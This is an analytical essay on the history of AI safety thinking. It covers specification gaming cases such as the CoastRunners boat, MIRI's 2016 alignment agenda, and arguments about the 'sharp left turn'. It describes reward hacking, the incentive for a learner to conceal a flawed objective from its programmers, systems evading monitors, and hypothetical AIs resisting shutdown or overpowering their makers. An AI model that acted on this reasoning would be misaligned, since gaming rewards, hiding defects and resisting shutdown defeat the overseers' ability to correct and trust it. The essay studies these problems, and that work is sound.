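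Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) made a bigger change in *Specification gaming*, describing the targets as a "shaping reward", which is extra reward that a designer gives along the way to make a task easier to learn. They note that shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, this means the designer assigns a value to every situation and rewards the agent only for the change in value. A boat that circles back to where it started would then gain no shaping reward overall.

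In the original account, the targets were the source of the game's own score, which OpenAI had adopted in the belief that it tracked finishing. The potential-based method is a known fix for a different problem, how to add learning aids safely to a reward that is already correct. OpenAI had not added the targets to such a reward, so using the method wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI had picked the wrong measure.

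Clark and Amodei begin by saying that RL algorithms can break in surprising ways, and they want algorithms that don't attempt such exploits. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind attribute the behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task rather than to a flaw in the algorithm. They add that a clever exploit is a good sign for someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm pursues a given objective. The boat fits their account better, since the algorithm found a way to score more points than the human players.

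Their account also implies that correct specification becomes more important as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. This supports the claim that gaming has some of the same causes in weak and capable systems, but it weakens the claim that the problem can be seen early. If OpenAI had trained a worse agent that never found the lagoon, the score might have seemed a good measure of racing.

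The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, presents the case as an accident with a victim in its entry *Incident 65*. The entry alleges that OpenAI "developed and deployed" a system that harmed OpenAI, and an automated classification puts the problem after deployment. The only report attached to the entry is the 2016 post, which describes an experiment and calls the behaviour harmless. The boat's behaviour was therefore not an accident under the definition in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which requires harm. A longer description, on a test copy of the database, wrongly calls CoastRunners a plane-racing game in which the AI flew around an island.

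Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), written for teaching, stays closer to the original and treats the score as a proxy for winning. By September 2026, Rogero was using the boat as an early example in a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks, though he cites DeepMind's version and not OpenAI's. He observes that simple algorithms found such tricks "more or less by accident", which fits METR's point about what the boat could know. The progression shows that later systems gamed their measures in more sophisticated ways, but not that anyone could have foreseen the later cases from a boat that understood nothing about racing.

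### Was it just a badly chosen score?

Irpan was annoyed when the post came out, because he thought its point, that RL does strange things when the reward is wrong, was "blindingly obvious". He later grudgingly admitted that it was a good post. Even if its point was obvious, the boat was the most compelling video he could find when he wrote about misspecified rewards himself, and other people had used it in presentations to draw attention to the problem.

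Clark and Amodei explain that designers settle for a proxy because they often struggle to put their full intention into a reward, or can't do it at all. This is a weak defence of OpenAI's choice for CoastRunners. The goal was easy to state, and Irpan's reward of 1 for finishing within a given time and 0 otherwise would express it.

Such a reward may be too hard to learn from. An agent that starts by steering at random might never finish in time, so it would receive only zero rewards. Frequent rewards give it something to learn from, but they also create loopholes. Irpan thought that writing a reward function wasn't especially difficult, but that it was hard to write one that encouraged the right behaviour and was still learnable. This is a better reply to the objection than the one in the post, because even a competent designer who knows exactly what the goal is can face this difficulty.

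Noticing the mistake does not always fix it, either. Irpan recounts a talk about a simulated robot hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail. The researcher rewarded it for how far the nail went in, and it punched the nail with its limbs. The researcher then added a reward for picking up the hammer, so the robot picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. Irpan says he heard the story second-hand and had not seen a video.

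Clark and Amodei's answer works much better for tasks whose goal is hard to write down. Irpan cites a 2017 project in which researchers at the software company Salesforce used RL to train a text summariser to score well on ROUGE, an automatic metric. The summariser got the highest score but wrote broken, fragmentary summaries, and the researchers ended up using a different model. They couldn't have switched to the correct formula for a good summary, because there isn't one. Even extra care doesn't guarantee a sound measure. METR tried to make its test tasks robust to cheating, but recent models still found ways around the scoring.

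OpenAI did choose a bad score for CoastRunners, but reward hacking is still a wider problem, and Irpan himself thought so. He was tired of hearing about superhuman AIs that turn the world into paperclips, and he saw no reason to speculate that far when present-day examples "happen all the time".

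## MIRI's agenda for advanced machine learning systems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how to make smarter-than-human AI systems do what their operators intend. Its earlier work was mostly mathematical theory about idealised reasoners and made no assumption about how anyone would build such a system. In 2016 MIRI assigned half its team to the narrower question of what would follow if techniques like those of the day produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose learning and decision-making rival a human's across many fields.

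MIRI's agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, July 2016), came out a month after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Jessica Taylor, who led the work, explained its assumptions in a talk that became *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that future systems would resemble stronger versions of existing ones, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that it was worth building systems limited to a particular task, such as curing cancer. She wasn't confident that all three were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention.

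Taylor imagined that existing systems kept getting higher scores on the tasks they already did, and asked what would go wrong. This method accepts the claim of shared causes, because it expects a capable system to fail through the same gap between its score and what its designers intended as a weak one. MIRI disagreed with the rest of the continuity assumption.

### Where to start

MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the agenda, places it between MIRI's 2014 theoretical agenda and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". According to the post, the 2014 agenda starts with the long-term problems that people understand least, since those probably need the most work and could most change the overall picture. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" starts with the long-term problems that apply best to current systems, since those are easiest to connect to existing research.

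The post also matches up the topics, in some cases only roughly.

| Topic in MIRI's agenda | What it asks | Nearest topic in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Can a system notice when its training data don't settle a case? | Robustness to distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | Can a system imitate a person doing difficult work? | None |
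| Informed oversight | Can a system act in ways that an overseer can judge accurately? | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Can a system pursue a state of the world and not a sensor reading? | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | Can a system avoid freak cases that technically count? | None |
| Impact measures | Can a system reach its goal with few side effects? | Negative side effects |
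| Mild optimization | Can a system stop once it has done well enough? | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Can a system lack any reason to deceive people or compete for resources? | None |

Safe exploration, the fifth problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", has no counterpart in MIRI's agenda.

Taylor argued in her talk that researchers could be more confident when relatively independent approaches reached similar conclusions. But the two agendas were not very independent, so the overlap in the table is weak evidence that both groups had found the right problems. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", supplied many of the initial ideas for MIRI's list, and Taylor and colleagues also thank Amodei and Olah for a smaller contribution.

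### Better players, more loopholes

Taylor and colleagues introduce the problem of gaming a reward with the example of a learner that plays video games and receives the score as its reward. If it finds a glitch that produces very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers care about. A more capable learner is better at finding glitches, so improving the learner can make it less likely to win as intended.

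Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent playing a game as intended scores 100 points for every move it can plan ahead, and that one sequence of twelve button presses triggers a glitch worth 10,000 points. Agents that plan three, six and nine moves ahead score 300, 600 and 900 points, each playing better than the last. An agent that plans twelve moves ahead finds the glitch and stops playing properly, and a tester who had seen only the first three results would have had no warning.

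As a simple real example, Taylor and colleagues cite a program that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play old Nintendo games. They call it a fairly weak reinforcement learner, although it mostly worked by search. From a short recording of a person playing, it picked out the numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up. It tried many sequences of button presses and kept those that raised the numbers most. In Super Mario Bros. it exploited a bug that counts Mario as stomping on an enemy whenever he is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, paused the game just before losing, and left it paused.

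The program shows that even a crude system finds loopholes, but it doesn't show that a better system plays worse. Murphy found that searching more possible futures generally improved its play, and the Mario bug carried it further through the level, which is what a human player would want. OpenAI's boat, which came five months after the agenda, was a better example of a high score without the intended result. Supporting the argument would require comparing a weaker and a stronger agent on the same game, and neither case does this.

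### The ignorance test

If more capable systems find more loopholes, a remedy that works on a weak system may work only because the system is weak. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or being unable to come up with a particular strategy. They also consider a solution inadequate if it works in theory but is too inefficient in practice, warning that this would open a gap between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently.

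"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" does not go through the ten remedies in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but one of them, adversarial blinding, shows how the test works. Blinding keeps an agent from understanding how its reward is generated. That is a fact the agent could discover, so blinding fails the test outright.

Model lookahead does better at first. The designer penalises any plan in which the agent foresees tampering with its reward, so the penalty catches more tampering as the agent's forecasts improve. But the designer has to specify which forecasts count as tampering. If the designer lists rewriting the reward program and forgets about talking the human judge into a higher score, the penalty works only until the agent thinks of the judge. Model lookahead therefore fails the second half of the test unless the designer can describe tampering in general.

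The phrase "in the long term" matters because a remedy that fails the test may still be useful for years. The test is also of little help in predicting how long a given remedy will last, which a product developer would want to know.

Taylor and colleagues have very strong guarantees in mind, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They mention that "Knows What It Knows" learning comes close in simple settings. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits its data, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. If every Soviet tank in its training photographs stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, the learner would ask about an American tank in sunshine. It asks a limited number of questions and, under certain conditions, makes no critical errors. But efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee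 requires one of those hypotheses to be correct. Nobody knew how to extend the method to a large neural network.

### A strawberry and a picture of one

The topic closest to reward hacking is "generalizable environmental goals". MIRI's announcement of the project gave the example of a system whose goal is to put a strawberry in a room. Tricking its sensors into detecting a strawberry would not achieve that goal. The full agenda makes the same argument using a sandwich.

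Suppose the designers train the system with a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a reward button when there is a strawberry in the room. The system could place a printed photograph in front of the camera and a pebble of the right weight on the scale, and fool the person too. Nothing in the training data would separate this trick from success, because both produce the same readings. More sensors would make the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this would work for more capable systems, since it works only if the system can't fool all the sensors and the person at once. They want a system that would give the trick a low score even if it knew how to carry it out.

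They sketch one way to do this. The system has a detailed internal model of the world, and a function φ compresses each state of that model into a short list of numbers. A person puts a real strawberry in the room while the system watches, which supplies a goal state *G*. The utility of any other state *S* is then

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²,

so a state scores higher the closer its compressed description is to that of the goal. Everything depends on φ, which must place a real strawberry near *G* and a fake one far away.

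Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing φ so that it helps predict what the system would observe after any action it might take. The photograph and the strawberry look the same from the camera's current position, but moving the camera would reveal that the photograph is flat. Because the two states would lead to different observations, φ should distinguish them.

A delusion box defeats this version. If the system unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a virtual world containing a perfect strawberry, every later observation will match the real thing. But just before it enters the virtual world, it can still turn back and find the room empty, so that earlier state should be far from the goal. Taylor and colleagues propose letting φ change only slowly. If the earlier state is 10 units from the real strawberry and φ can move at most 1 unit per step, the next state, inside the box, is at least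 9 units away and scores badly.

The limit applies to each step, so a system might still manage to cut itself off gradually. The limit also can't be too strict, because φ has to register the arrival of a real strawberry. Taylor and colleagues call the idea worth exploring and say it needs more theoretical and experimental work.

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" also claims that the whole problem of reward hacking can be traced to a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean wireheading, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that dispenses its reward, and the claim is reasonable for that problem. It is less helpful for OpenAI's boat. The boat did hit its targets, so it already had a goal about the game's environment, but that goal was the wrong one to specify.

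Taylor also didn't think solving this problem would be enough. In her talk, a robot earns its reward when a person presses a button to rate its sandwich. A sufficiently capable robot would have an incentive to take the button and press it itself. But a robot that truly valued having a sandwich in the room could also cause trouble. If it had a 99.9 per cent chance of making one, it could raise the odds slightly by stopping anyone from switching it off.

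### Leaving the glitch alone

Mild optimization is MIRI's response to that last difficulty, and it is also relevant to reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues observe that many existing systems are mild only because they lack the resources to optimize harder. They propose building Atari-style games with glitches that an agent could trigger through a clever sequence of actions, so that researchers could look for methods that score well without using the glitches. Like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", MIRI's agenda proposes experiments on reward hacking in toy environments.

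One candidate method is the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015. It ranks the available actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent. If there are a thousand equally likely actions and one of the best ten exploits a glitch, a quantilizer will choose that action one time in ten. An agent that always takes the best action will choose it every time if it ranks first. With a 1 per cent cutoff, no action can become more than a hundred times as likely as it would be under a purely random choice.

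The quantilizer comes closer to passing the ignorance test, because it may have information about the glitch and still usually not use it. But if the ten highest-scoring plans out of a thousand all use glitches, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent will use a glitch every time. The designer therefore needs a starting distribution in which bad plans are very rare but good ones are common enough to appear in the top 1 per cent. Taylor and colleagues regard finding one as the main difficulty.

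### Hiding the defect

Taylor and colleagues next consider a learner that, unlike those described so far, may have a reason to hide something. This learner can represent facts about what its programmers believe and want. If the programmers discover that its objective is wrong, they will want to repair it, and the repaired learner will probably leave the present objective unmet because it will pursue something else. A learner that understands this has an incentive to conceal the defect. The argument doesn't require malice or self-awareness, since Taylor and colleagues count any system that optimises an objective function as having goals.

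A little algebra shows when the incentive arises. Let *V* be how well the present objective fares if nobody interferes, and *W* how well it fares after a repair. Let *p* be the chance that the programmers notice the defect if the learner hides nothing, and *q* the chance if it tries to hide it. Hiding is worth

(*p* − *q*) × (*V* − *W*),

less whatever the attempt costs. For the boat, *p* equals *q*, because it had no means of affecting what anyone noticed, so it gained nothing by hiding. The incentive grows as *q* falls, which happens as the learner gets better at misleading people.

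This argument directly challenges the idea that people will notice reward hacking early. The cause is a wrong objective, as in the boat example, but the visible symptom disappears in exactly the systems where it matters most. Yet the argument as it stood in 2016 leaves room for a warning. Before any system becomes a master deceiver, there should be clumsy learners whose attempts at deception lower the chance of detection only slightly. If they lose little by trying, they will still try, and people will catch most of them. To rule out that warning, MIRI needed a reason why a partly capable learner would wait until it was better at deception.

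In a talk at Google, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued more broadly that safety work on current systems is not necessarily the kind that more capable ones will need, even if "it's all just AI". He noted that rockets and aeroplanes both depend on materials science and aerodynamics, but a far higher proportion of rockets explode because they operate under greater stress and small faults do more damage. He thought the equivalent stress in AI increases once a system models how its operators' beliefs affect its success and how its own actions affect those beliefs.

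The analogy explains why old remedies might fail, but engineers learned things from aeroplanes that helped with rockets. Soares himself argued from a weak system, the evolved circuit that turned into a radio, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also cites. He argued that if such a simple program could surprise its makers, a much smarter one would be even harder to anticipate.

### From concealment to the "sharp left turn"

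Yudkowsky supplied the missing reason for a system to wait in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay first published in June 2022. He argued that some problems may first appear only when a system is already fully dangerous. His example is a system that has a real option to defeat its makers, but seriously evaluates it only when it expects to succeed and to gain little by waiting another month. A system that understood the consequences of being caught would therefore have no reason to make a clumsy early attempt. The argument doesn't cover a system that misjudges its chances, which might well act too soon.

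He also expected superintelligent systems to deceive their programmers, among other problems. Knowing nothing else about the order in which these problems would appear, he guessed that deception would come roughly halfway through, so around half of them would first appear after deception had begun. The same guess implies that the other half would appear earlier, while systems were still honest enough to study.

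Yudkowsky conceded that people who correctly foresee a problem could try to produce it in a laboratory before it would otherwise appear, which is roughly what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed to do with delusion boxes. But he wrote that they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still hold when the real ones arrive. He thought this sounded "possibly kinda hard". These are conditions for complete safety, though, and an experiment that solved one problem in advance would still have been worth doing.

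In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky returned to the strawberry problem in more general terms. He argued that no known method could reliably aim a system at things in the world rather than at its sense data and reward, and that a very capable system optimising its reward signal would seize control of the signal and kill anyone who might interfere.

Later in June 2022, Soares named the break the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow goals stated in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions well, so OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, into fields like physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour doesn't. It starts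 to avoid being shut down and deceives people when that helps.

Soares explains the difference by arguing that many different tasks reward the same accurate ways of thinking, so a system tends to learn them whatever it is trained on, while nothing comparable pushes its objective towards the one its developers wanted. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them appetites for food and sex rather than a wish to pass on genes. Once people became clever enough, they invented contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes.

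### Replies to Soares

Soares reports several objections himself. One is that a larger body, such as a government, would have a slightly weaker system before a small team could build one able to threaten the world, and could use it to keep the team's system in check. He answers that humans outstripped other animals abruptly. His critics reply that natural selection didn't optimise very intelligently, that humans may not have been so far above the trend, or that their advantage came from culture, which would already exist for AI systems to use. Soares doesn't answer these replies, but remarks, correctly, that people who don't believe in a hard problem won't solve it.

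The objection about natural selection seems the most serious. Developers can notice that their methods are failing and change them, which natural selection couldn't do, and Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance. He says that a full defence would require explaining why existing proposals still don't look promising. In a follow-up post, he reviewed a range of them and concluded that the field was neglecting the problem.

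Another objection is that Soares's view can't be tested, because he expects weak systems to look well behaved whether or not he is right. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, though he couldn't say in advance which levels. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient. On his view, good behaviour in weak systems gives little reassurance, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

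The most direct reply to Soares is the reverse of his claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, presents both arguments and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI system acts on its own and how much people supervise it. The reviewer ends up mostly pessimistic, but suggests some approaches that might work.

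## What the authors expected weak systems to teach about strong ones

Soares and Yudkowsky argued that good behaviour in a weak system reveals little about a strong one. Amodei and colleagues had nonetheless asked researchers to study weak systems. They support the three parts of the continuity assumption to different degrees. They affirm that failures in weak and strong systems have the same causes, hope that remedies found in weak systems will work in strong ones, and give more reasons to doubt than to believe that problems will be visible early.

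### Causes, remedies and early sight in the paper

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that its "fundamental challenges" will become more important as AI advances and takes on more of society's work. Amodei and colleagues suggest that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem" and expect it to become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. Their evidence is that examples had turned up in many fields, including circuit design and advertising. These examples show that the problem was widespread in 2016, but every working system among them was weak, so extending the problem to capable systems is a forecast.

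"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six sources of gaming. One of them, environmental embedding, supports the forecast without any evidence from weak systems, because a very capable agent can reach the machinery behind its reward at least as easily as a cleaning robot can. Other sources might matter less as agents improve. For instance, a robot with better cameras sees more of the office, which would reduce the problem of partially observed goals.

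The papers offer less support for expecting remedies to transfer from weak systems to strong ones. Amodei and colleagues write that the empirical study of practical safety problems is likely to be "robustly useful" against short- and long-term risks. That phrase describes the research, not the ten remedies, and research can be useful by showing that a remedy fails. They say only that the remedies could lessen the problem and might be scaled up or combined. In their conclusion, they call for an approach to safety that stays relevant as autonomous systems become more powerful, but this is an aim, not a finding. Taylor and colleagues treat the same aim as a requirement, counting a solution as useful for the future only if it applies to systems far more capable than those of 2016.

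"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions a safety method that had not carried over from one technology to the next. Amodei and colleagues call the formal verification of the entire US federal aircraft collision avoidance system an impressive success, but add that formal verification often isn't feasible for modern machine learning.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* never claims that small accidents in weak systems would give early warning of large ones in strong systems. It comes closest when it says that developers can correct these problems without too much harm as they test and revise, but it says this only of the relatively simple systems of the day. Its conclusion calls small accidents "a very concrete threat" and the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge". If the paper had assumed that large accidents would first appear as small ones, it could have proposed gauging the large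 risk by counting the small accidents. Its reasons for preventing small accidents are the harm itself and the loss of public trust that would follow.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two reasons why problems might not be noticed early. A capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. A safety check that relies on a trained model may also fail silently when the model meets unfamiliar data.

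### Amodei's interview

That summer, Olah called the paper's problems "long-term research questions" that were minor at the time, while Amodei described the paper's focus as shorter-term issues in an August interview that Conn recorded. Both descriptions can be right only if the short-term and long-term problems are largely the same, which is the claim of shared causes.

Amodei came to the subject through faults in working systems. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings of unaccented Americans did terribly on accented or noisy speech, and image software at Google had given people of colour a grossly offensive label. Neither case involved reward hacking. He told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in an interview that he found the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking. But he believed that machine learning researchers should for now stick to the kinds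 of system that already existed, and that this would prepare them better if the more extreme scenarios arrived.

Amodei said more plainly than the paper had that present-day accidents and long-term risks share causes. He thought the risks that worried Bostrom were instances of the paper's problems, particularly side effects and reward hacking, and that some of Bostrom's scenarios would follow if a system more powerful than humans had those problems. He hoped that work on present problems would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues", and expected it to have a lot of relevance "if we work on them in the right way".

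He did not explain what the right way was, though the hope depends on it. A researcher could spend years adjusting how CoastRunners awards points and learn nothing about capable agents. MIRI's ignorance test, which rejects remedies that depend on a system's weakness, might have provided the missing criterion.

Amodei's main argument was that researchers can learn by guessing that a system has some problem, testing it, finding that part of the guess was right, and trying again. He thought that science in general had gained a great deal from this kind of feedback, and a theorist working without experiments has no such check on mistakes. But the method can't correct faults that tests don't reveal, such as those that exist only in systems nobody has built or those that a system conceals during the test.

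The published transcript prints both Baum's question about reward hacking and the answer under Baum's name, but the answer is almost certainly Amodei's, since it describes what "we discuss" in the paper. The speaker says that machine learning systems can be literal-minded, "at least in the way we design ...", a qualification that bears on whether weak and strong systems would fail for the same reasons. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei hopes that future systems will have more common sense.

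Bostrom's defenders had already argued that a system can know what its makers meant and still pursue the goal it has. The argument that reward hacking has the same causes in weak and strong systems can therefore hold even if strong systems understand much more. If reward hacking instead came from taking instructions too literally, common sense would fix it, and strong systems would do it less than weak ones.

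### Steinhardt and Christiano

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits informal writings by two of its authors with inspiring parts of it. One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, had published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* in 2015. He defined "advanced" AI as technology that does more complex and more general tasks than existing systems could, and "highly capable" AI as technology that outperforms humans in all or nearly all domains. When some people are thinking of current products and others of superintelligence, they can easily overlook the first category. Steinhardt also discussed ordinary and extraordinary engineering under separate headings before turning to near-term research with long-term goals. The 2016 paper doesn't divide engineering this way.

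In November 2016, Paul Christiano urged researchers to prepare for what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built by scaling up known techniques without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. If AGI came by some other route, he still thought it very likely to use many of the same techniques and so to share many of the same difficulties. This is a direct argument that problems in weak and strong systems have shared causes, and it doesn't require confidence about how AGI will arrive.

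Christiano responded to the objection that researchers in 2016 didn't know the details of the systems they were preparing for. He argued that not knowing a detail slows the work by only a limited amount. If the most likely version of that detail has probability *p*, learning the truth in advance can speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*.

For illustration, say AGI might use one of five designs, and the likeliest has a 25 per cent chance. A team that prepares only for that design has a 75 per cent chance of wasting its effort. Knowing the right design from the start would make its work at most four times as productive, so not knowing is a real loss but no reason to wait. This holds only if the right design is among the five. Andrew Ng expected human-level AI to need significantly different algorithms, and if he was right that nobody had yet thought of them, the team might be preparing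 for the wrong thing.

Christiano expected less from experiments than Amodei did. Existing systems gave researchers something concrete to think about, but he thought people could build prosaic AGI without learning anything that made it easier to align. He considered the existing alignment proposals so unfinished that researchers needed better ideas before they would know which experiments to run.

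His example was an organisation run by a reinforcement learner that maximises profit. While the organisation is weak, its owners can control its hardware and reward signal, the law can restrain it, and it may benefit everyone. Once it is more powerful than its owners and the police, it could use the same skills to influence governments and to extort or manipulate people. Its objective hasn't changed, so the example supports the idea that problems in weak and strong systems share causes, but ownership and law can control the organisation only while it is weak. Early on, observers may also see little more than a profitable company.

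AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano nevertheless expected AI resembling current systems to be easier to align than MIRI believed. It also reports that the two sides counted different things as success. MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. A remedy that works for one generation of systems and then fails could meet Christiano's standard if the next generation can find a replacement, but not MIRI's.

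### Revisions in 2021 and 2026

Steinhardt and John Schulman, another co-author of the 2016 paper, returned to the subject in a new research agenda with Hendrycks and Carlini (2021). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes its list of problems as revised and expanded with five years of hindsight. It calls reward hacking "proxy gaming" and places OpenAI's boat beside some human cases. In one, a governor of Delhi is said to have offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In another, students protect their grade averages by choosing easy courses. The human cases support a broad version of the claim that weak and strong systems fail for the same reasons, since the people who bred cobras were far more capable than any boat-racing agent and still exploited a bad measure.

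The new agenda gives much less reason to expect that weak systems will reveal problems early. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases to show that models can have abilities their makers don't know about. OpenAI's GPT-3 language models became able to do arithmetic as they grew larger, although nobody had explicitly trained them to. Users of one image generator found after its release that adding the name of a video game engine to their requests greatly improved its pictures. A newly acquired ability might also let a model exploit a loophole that earlier versions could not, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss loopholes here.

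They also warn that some new abilities "may resist monitoring". An agent trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people because deception earns more approval. This is close to MIRI's argument about concealment. As precedents, they cite simple digital organisms that evolved to detect when a monitor was checking them and "play dead" until it stopped, and cars that Volkswagen designed to get past emissions tests.

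The organisms are imperfect evidence for the warning, because they were very simple and people caught them. Covert behaviour had therefore appeared in a mild form that researchers could study, as we would expect if weak systems reveal problems early. But a list of known deceptions includes only those that someone discovered, so it can't show how often monitoring fails.

Two arguments that Hendrycks and colleagues make about remedies are hard to reconcile. They expect that safety methods for software will not carry over to machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software. They also want safety research to begin early, because solutions need to hold up over years of scrutiny. Their example is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, whose flaw went unnoticed for years. That scrutiny helps most if the solution still applies afterwards, which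 it won't if every new kind of system makes the old remedies useless.

Amodei's tone had changed by 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* begins with the warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not have the maturity to use it. In 2016 he had described the things that might go wrong with machine learning as often "quite mundane", though he accepted that the extreme scenarios might eventually come. The 2026 opening concerns the power of AI in general, not reward hacking, so it is evidence that he thought the stakes were higher and closer, but not that he had changed his mind about what gaming in weak systems meant.

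### Gaming as an alarm

None of the 2016 texts by Amodei, Olah and their co-authors treats reward hacking as a signal that the field should slow down or change course. The only alarm Amodei and colleagues describe is the trip wire, which would alert the developers of one agent and stop it. They do not say what to conclude if trip wires went off in many laboratories, or how much reward hacking would be too much. When Baum asked whether more people should be working on safety, Amodei replied that the share had been too low a year earlier but might be reaching a healthier level. He hoped the usual dynamics of research would correct any remaining shortfall, as interesting results attracted more people.

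Reward hacking could not have served as an alarm merely by occurring, because agents were already exploiting bugs in video games when the paper came out. An alarm that rang whenever an agent gamed its reward would have been ringing from the first day. The general rule comes from probability theory. A sign changes the odds that danger is near according to

new odds = old odds × P(sign, if danger is near) / P(sign, if danger is far off).

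Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that dangerous gaming is close. If some agent somewhere is certain to game its reward whether or not danger is close, the fraction is 1, and another example like the boat leaves the estimate at 10 per cent. A sign that is much more likely when danger is close would be more informative. If its probability were 60 per cent when danger is close and 10 per cent otherwise, the fraction would be 6, the odds would go from 1:9 to 6:9, and the estimate would rise to 40 per cent.

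In 2016 researchers could have named several such signs. An agent might exploit a loophole even though it could report that its designers would object, which the boat could not have done. An agent might keep gaming its reward after developers had applied the best available remedies. Or it might behave well only when someone was watching. This last sign is the most worrying and the hardest to use, because an agent that never triggers a trip wire may be honest or may have recognised the trip wire.

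Christiano came nearest to naming a threshold. He thought that very strong evidence that nobody could align prosaic AGI would change researchers' priorities, and that people would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. The ordinary reward hacking of 2016 would not have met this threshold, because it required evidence that remedies had failed. But he did not say how many failed attempts would be enough, and he pointed out that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution.

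In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify a level of proxy gaming that should trigger action either. They do note that strong safety rules nearly always follow a catastrophe, and they want monitoring systems in general to give few false alarms, since operators who hear too many stop paying attention.

### The reception of an engineering problem

The engineering approach made more people willing to consider the subject. Amodei said in the interview that the response had been more positive than he expected, and that headlines had presented the paper as a practical and responsible treatment of AI concerns. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly disputed long-term fears about AI, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, because they couldn't see how anyone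 would work on the problem. Ng had made the same complaint, and the paper answered it with experiments that researchers could run.

Amodei was describing the success of his own paper, but other sources partly support him. A forum commenter under *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* liked that the robots' failures were nothing like those in the Terminator films, and thought some people might take them more seriously as a result. The short thread then turned to whether anyone could contain a superintelligence. The history chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes a similar change from speculation towards rigorous research across the study of existential risk from AI.

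Some press coverage was less restrained than Amodei remembered. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) appeared the day after Olah's announcement and opened with a recent project by Google's DeepMind and Oxford to develop "a kill switch for rogue AI systems". It repeated that the five problems were minor at the time and would matter more as machines got smarter. It then explained the examples of the vase, the wet mop and the change of workplace, but did not mention reward hacking.

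Etzioni's approval is weak evidence for the continuity assumption. A person can think that researchers should work on keeping cleaning robots from hiding messes without believing that the work will help with superintelligence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had said that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. This made the research easier to support, because people did not have to accept that a harmless hack might be an early form of a dangerous one.

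The less favourable reading is that this approach made later cases look routine. If reward hacking is a common engineering fault that developers find and fix, each new example confirms what researchers already expected. Irpan's reaction to the boat fits this reading, since he found its lesson obvious and said such things happened all the time. By 2018, another agent finding a loophole was unlikely to surprise an RL researcher.

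But Irpan's reaction doesn't show that the engineering approach caused the familiarity. Reward hacking was common and mostly harmless, and people get used to such things however they are described. A more alarming description might have had a worse effect, because critics could have pointed out that the boat had hurt nobody. There is no comparison group of researchers who learned about reward hacking as a warning of catastrophe, so we can't tell whether they would have reacted differently to the later cases.

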